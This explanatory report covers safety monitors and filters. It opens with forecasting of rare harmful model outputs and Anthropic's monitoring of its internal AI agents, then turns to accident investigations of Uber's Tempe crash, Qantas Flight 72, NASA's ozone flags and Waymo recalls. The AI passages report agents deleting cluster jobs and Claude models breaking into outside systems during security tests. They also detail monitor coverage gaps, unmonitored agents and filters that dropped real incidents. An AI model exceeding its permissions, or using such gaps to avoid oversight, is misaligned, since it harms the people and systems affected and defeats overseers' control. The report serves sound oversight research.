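The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is approximately straight.

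On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it again gives 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. None of the first 1,000 prompts would have looked dangerous in an ordinary test with one answer per prompt.

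Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a language model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have been off by a factor of thousands.

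Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. Ordinary prompts mostly determine the shape of a curve fitted to the whole sample, but the information about rare behavior is in the highest scores, so clipping those scores before the analysis would make the forecast useless.

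Many low-risk prompts can together matter as much as one dangerous prompt. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that future prompts will be of the same kind as the test prompts, only more numerous. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new uses for it violate this assumption. A forecast from ten scores also depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, where a rising maximum could be an early warning. Even then, the forecast would predict what the model does, not how often a monitor misses it.

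### Developers' monitoring of their own agents

Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally. In April 2026, Anthropic published figures on its monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview and other models used inside the company. Two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, examine the agents' activity afterward. One reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompt. They flagged 1.2% and 1% of the traffic they monitored.

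A filter then discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, leaving about 0.05% of the traffic that monitor checks. Another program summarizes the remaining cases and selects the most worrying. Researchers read about 50 records of agents' work each week.

Those later stages can filter out real problems. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitors flagged both, but the later stages did not pass either one on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behavior. Lowering the first monitor's threshold would not have helped, because that monitor had already flagged both incidents.

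Anthropic tested the later stages by adding records of five staged attacks to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. With only five cases, the true detection rate for similar attacks could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also says it regularly changes the filters without measuring how the changes affect detection.

The monitor that reads prompts checked a random 25% of actions in the most common agent programs, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involved tools. A 25% sample will probably miss a harmful action that occurs once, but if the action occurs ten times, the sample has a 94% chance of including at least one instance. The other monitor read all output containing extended reasoning from the common programs, which reduces the gap in coverage.

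Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. If a model attacks with the same probability at each of n independent opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as n grows. This is a reason to expect some evidence of repeated misbehavior that the company can still reverse. It offers little comfort about a single act that does irreversible damage. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents, as it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so the April coverage figures are out of date.

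A monitor can miss incidents if it does not receive the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million records with a cascade. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Assuming one record per incident, only about one in two million selected records belonged to a serious incident, so human review alone would have been impractical.

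### What outsiders could confirm

Most of these figures come from the company that runs the monitors, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has provided some outside checks. One of its staff members spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring before the April report and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

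Its October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), involved much less access. It covered part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but could not count missed incidents or check the figures against raw records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

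Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access that the announcement describes. They expect future reviews to have different terms, which may allow reviewers to confirm more.

### Missed cases

Reviewers can count the cases a monitor flags in live traffic and estimate how many of those flags are correct. The number of harmful cases the monitor missed is unknown, because nobody has labelled the unflagged traffic.

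Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges helps only if misses are fairly common. In the example with 10 harmful exchanges per million and a 98% detection rate, the monitor misses one harmful exchange in every five million exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about that many unflagged exchanges to expect to find one. Reviewers would need to read about three million and find no misses just to show with 95% confidence that misses are rarer than one in a million.

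Planting known harmful cases in the traffic, as Anthropic did with its five staged attacks, takes far less work. It measures detection only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of, but it can also reveal when part of the system has stopped working. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that software bugs around a classifier could let attacks through even when the classifier was sound. Such failures can last a long time. A summary of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed that some agents with access to sensitive resources had been unmonitored. Planted cases can expose gaps like these only if they pass through every route that real traffic takes, including any that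 nobody connected to a monitor.

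## Accidents involving false readings and suppressed alarms

Some failures of a filter or monitor are discovered only because they cause an accident. Investigators can then reconstruct what the system sensed and how its rules treated an unusual reading, sometimes to within a fraction of a second.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

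The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its perception system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other," then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, and it treated every "other" object as stationary.

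| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
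| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have needed to track her continuously to predict her path, because it did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing midblock, so the event was unusual but foreseeable.

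The sensors tracked the woman for more than four seconds before the system recognized the danger. Its classification of her was unreliable, but her successive positions were evidence that she was crossing the road. The system discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, and so lost the more useful information.

A second rule then delayed the response. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme maneuvers.

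The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car was about 22 meters away when the delay began. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if it had started braking immediately, within the system's limits, it would still have been traveling at a little over 30 mph when it reached her. To stop completely within those limits, it needed about 42 meters, or slightly more than two seconds' warning. The delay therefore probably made the impact worse, but the car was already too close to stop because the system had failed to predict her path earlier.

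The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than either rule, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators.

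The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a response may be technically reasonable in a system that is still under development and expected to produce false alarms. It objected that the delay, together with the decision not to brake just to reduce the severity of a crash, removed layers of protection. The arrangement resembled a cascade in which a person was the second check, but she did not know that she had a case to review.

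Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system during self-driving tests, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber made several changes:

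- The system kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock.
- Uber shortened the braking delay and then removed it. The system could now brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and could increase the braking four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each car carried two operators.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation included several changes, so it does not show how much each one helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

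### Qantas Flight 72

The Qantas Flight 72 accident is useful here because investigators documented exactly how a filter meant to reject false spikes let some through. The flight computers ran conventional software with no learned components.

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly pitched down, throwing many people against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured.

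The cause was a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers automatically push the nose down. Three separate units supplied the computers with readings. ATSB describes the filter, which worked as follows:

1. The computers compared each reading with the median of the three, 25 times a second.
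2. If the readings agreed, the computers used the average of readings 1 and 2, and limited how quickly this value could change.
3. If reading 1 or 2 was too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, the computers rejected the unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
5. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers used the current average once, without the limit on its rate of change or the usual check against the median. They then returned to step 2.

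This filter could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting error or a gradual drift in one unit. It failed when one spike started the 1.2-second period and another was present at its end. The table shows the sequence that reproduced the first pitch-down in Airbus's simulation.

| Time | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
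| Before 1 second | Normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. The second spike entered the calculation through the one unchecked sample. After it ended, the limit on the rate of change slowed the return to the correct value. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

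The median of the three readings would have been 2.3° throughout. Airbus did not use it because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, while sensor 1 was on the left. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both sensors on the right could be wrong at once, and the median of three readings is reliable only if at most one is wrong.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second memory after a test flight in December 1991, when an earlier version of the filter rejected unit 1 even though it was correct and the other two were temporarily wrong. Engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value while maneuvering, so they required a fresh reading after that. Accepting that reading unchecked kept the filter from ignoring a real change for too long, but it also let the false spike through.

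Airbus missed this possibility in its safety assessment. The company knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight, which would make two spikes separated by the wrong interval extremely unlikely. On Flight 72, one faulty unit produced dozens. The ATSB reports in its text that the flight data recorder captured 42 spikes in the angle of attack, but the counts in its table add up to 55. The true number is unknown because the recorder saved only one of the 16 values that the unit sent each second. Many of the spikes probably had a common cause, in which the unit attached the value of one measurement to the label of another.

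Another timing rule applied below 500 feet, where the computers' stall protection pushed the nose down only after at least two seconds of high angle of attack. The computers would reject any unit whose reading spiked for more than one second, so this fault could not trigger the protection at low altitude.

Airbus first told crews to switch off any unit that showed signs of the fault. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the later software redesign, which removed the 1.2-second memory and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings fluctuate suspiciously. Under the old rules, a unit could produce any number of spikes without being rejected, as long as each lasted less than a second. Like Uber's new tracking method, the redesigned software uses a longer history to evaluate an unusual reading.

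### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

A popular story holds that NASA missed the Antarctic ozone hole because its software threw out unusually low satellite readings. The Lawrence Hall of Science teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats it. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard a version that blamed robust statistics and asked NASA what had happened. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) published the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team.

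According to McPeters, the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for total ozone overhead, but did not delete them. Nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, the number of flags rose suddenly. RealClimate (2017) likewise reports that the team noticed the increase and investigated it.

The team compared the satellite readings with measurements from a ground station at the South Pole. The station reported a normal 300 units, but its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. This error made the correct satellite data look doubtful. Bhartia and McPeters write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the station's data from October 1984 confirmed the satellite readings. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, but British scientists published their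 own discovery first, in May 1985.

The popular story is partly true. The software calculated ozone levels by comparing measurements with standard profiles that covered only 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. Bhartia and McPeters acknowledge that this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica until the team extended the range. The flags still made recovery possible, because the flagged readings remained available and the sudden increase in flags was itself a warning. Hampel's advice to check outliers against redundant measurements was sound here too, but the check depended on the accuracy of the second instrument.

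### Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

A more recent incident shows that a system can detect an unusual hazard and still respond badly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi reached a flooded section of road in San Antonio. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the section as impassable and gives the speed limit as 40 mph. The car slowed but drove into the water, and the flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was injured.

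Waymo's software could detect possible flooding and still not stop the car. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be impassable. Slowing down is a sensible first response if the water might be shallow, but it helps only if the car then stops before entering water that could carry it away.

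The recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles, and the permanent remedy was still under development, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). In the meantime, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company paused service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta despite these measures.

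In another incident, a remote worker's wrong answer overrode a car's correct initial response. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent the worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove past. There was no crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings, which also state that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

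Waymo had already recalled its software over similar behavior. In a September 2025 case described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. By November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether the software fix had worked, because reports of cars passing stopped buses had continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Even if the cars recognized school buses better, a remote worker could still give a wrong answer.

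### Cases that nobody counts

Accident investigations start when something goes wrong, so investigators seldom count the times a filter worked. In the Tempe case, they established that the one-second delay held back a response to a real danger. To judge whether the delay did more harm than good overall, they would also need to know how often it had prevented needless braking, and how often that braking would have caused a crash.

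That benefit could have been significant, because a car that brakes without warning may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures do not show how many of the collisions followed a false alarm.

Failures that cause no harm also go uncounted. If the delay had held back braking in an earlier emergency but the operator had reacted in time, there would have been no accident to investigate.

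The ATSB found only one case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw in the Airbus filter led to a pitch-down, even though spikes occurred on many flights. The filter must therefore have handled many false readings safely. But with only one accident, the underlying rate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5 million flight hours to one in a billion. The certification guidance allowed a failure this serious at most once in 10 million hours, and Airbus's own target was less than once in a billion, so this record is not enough to determine whether the design met either standard.
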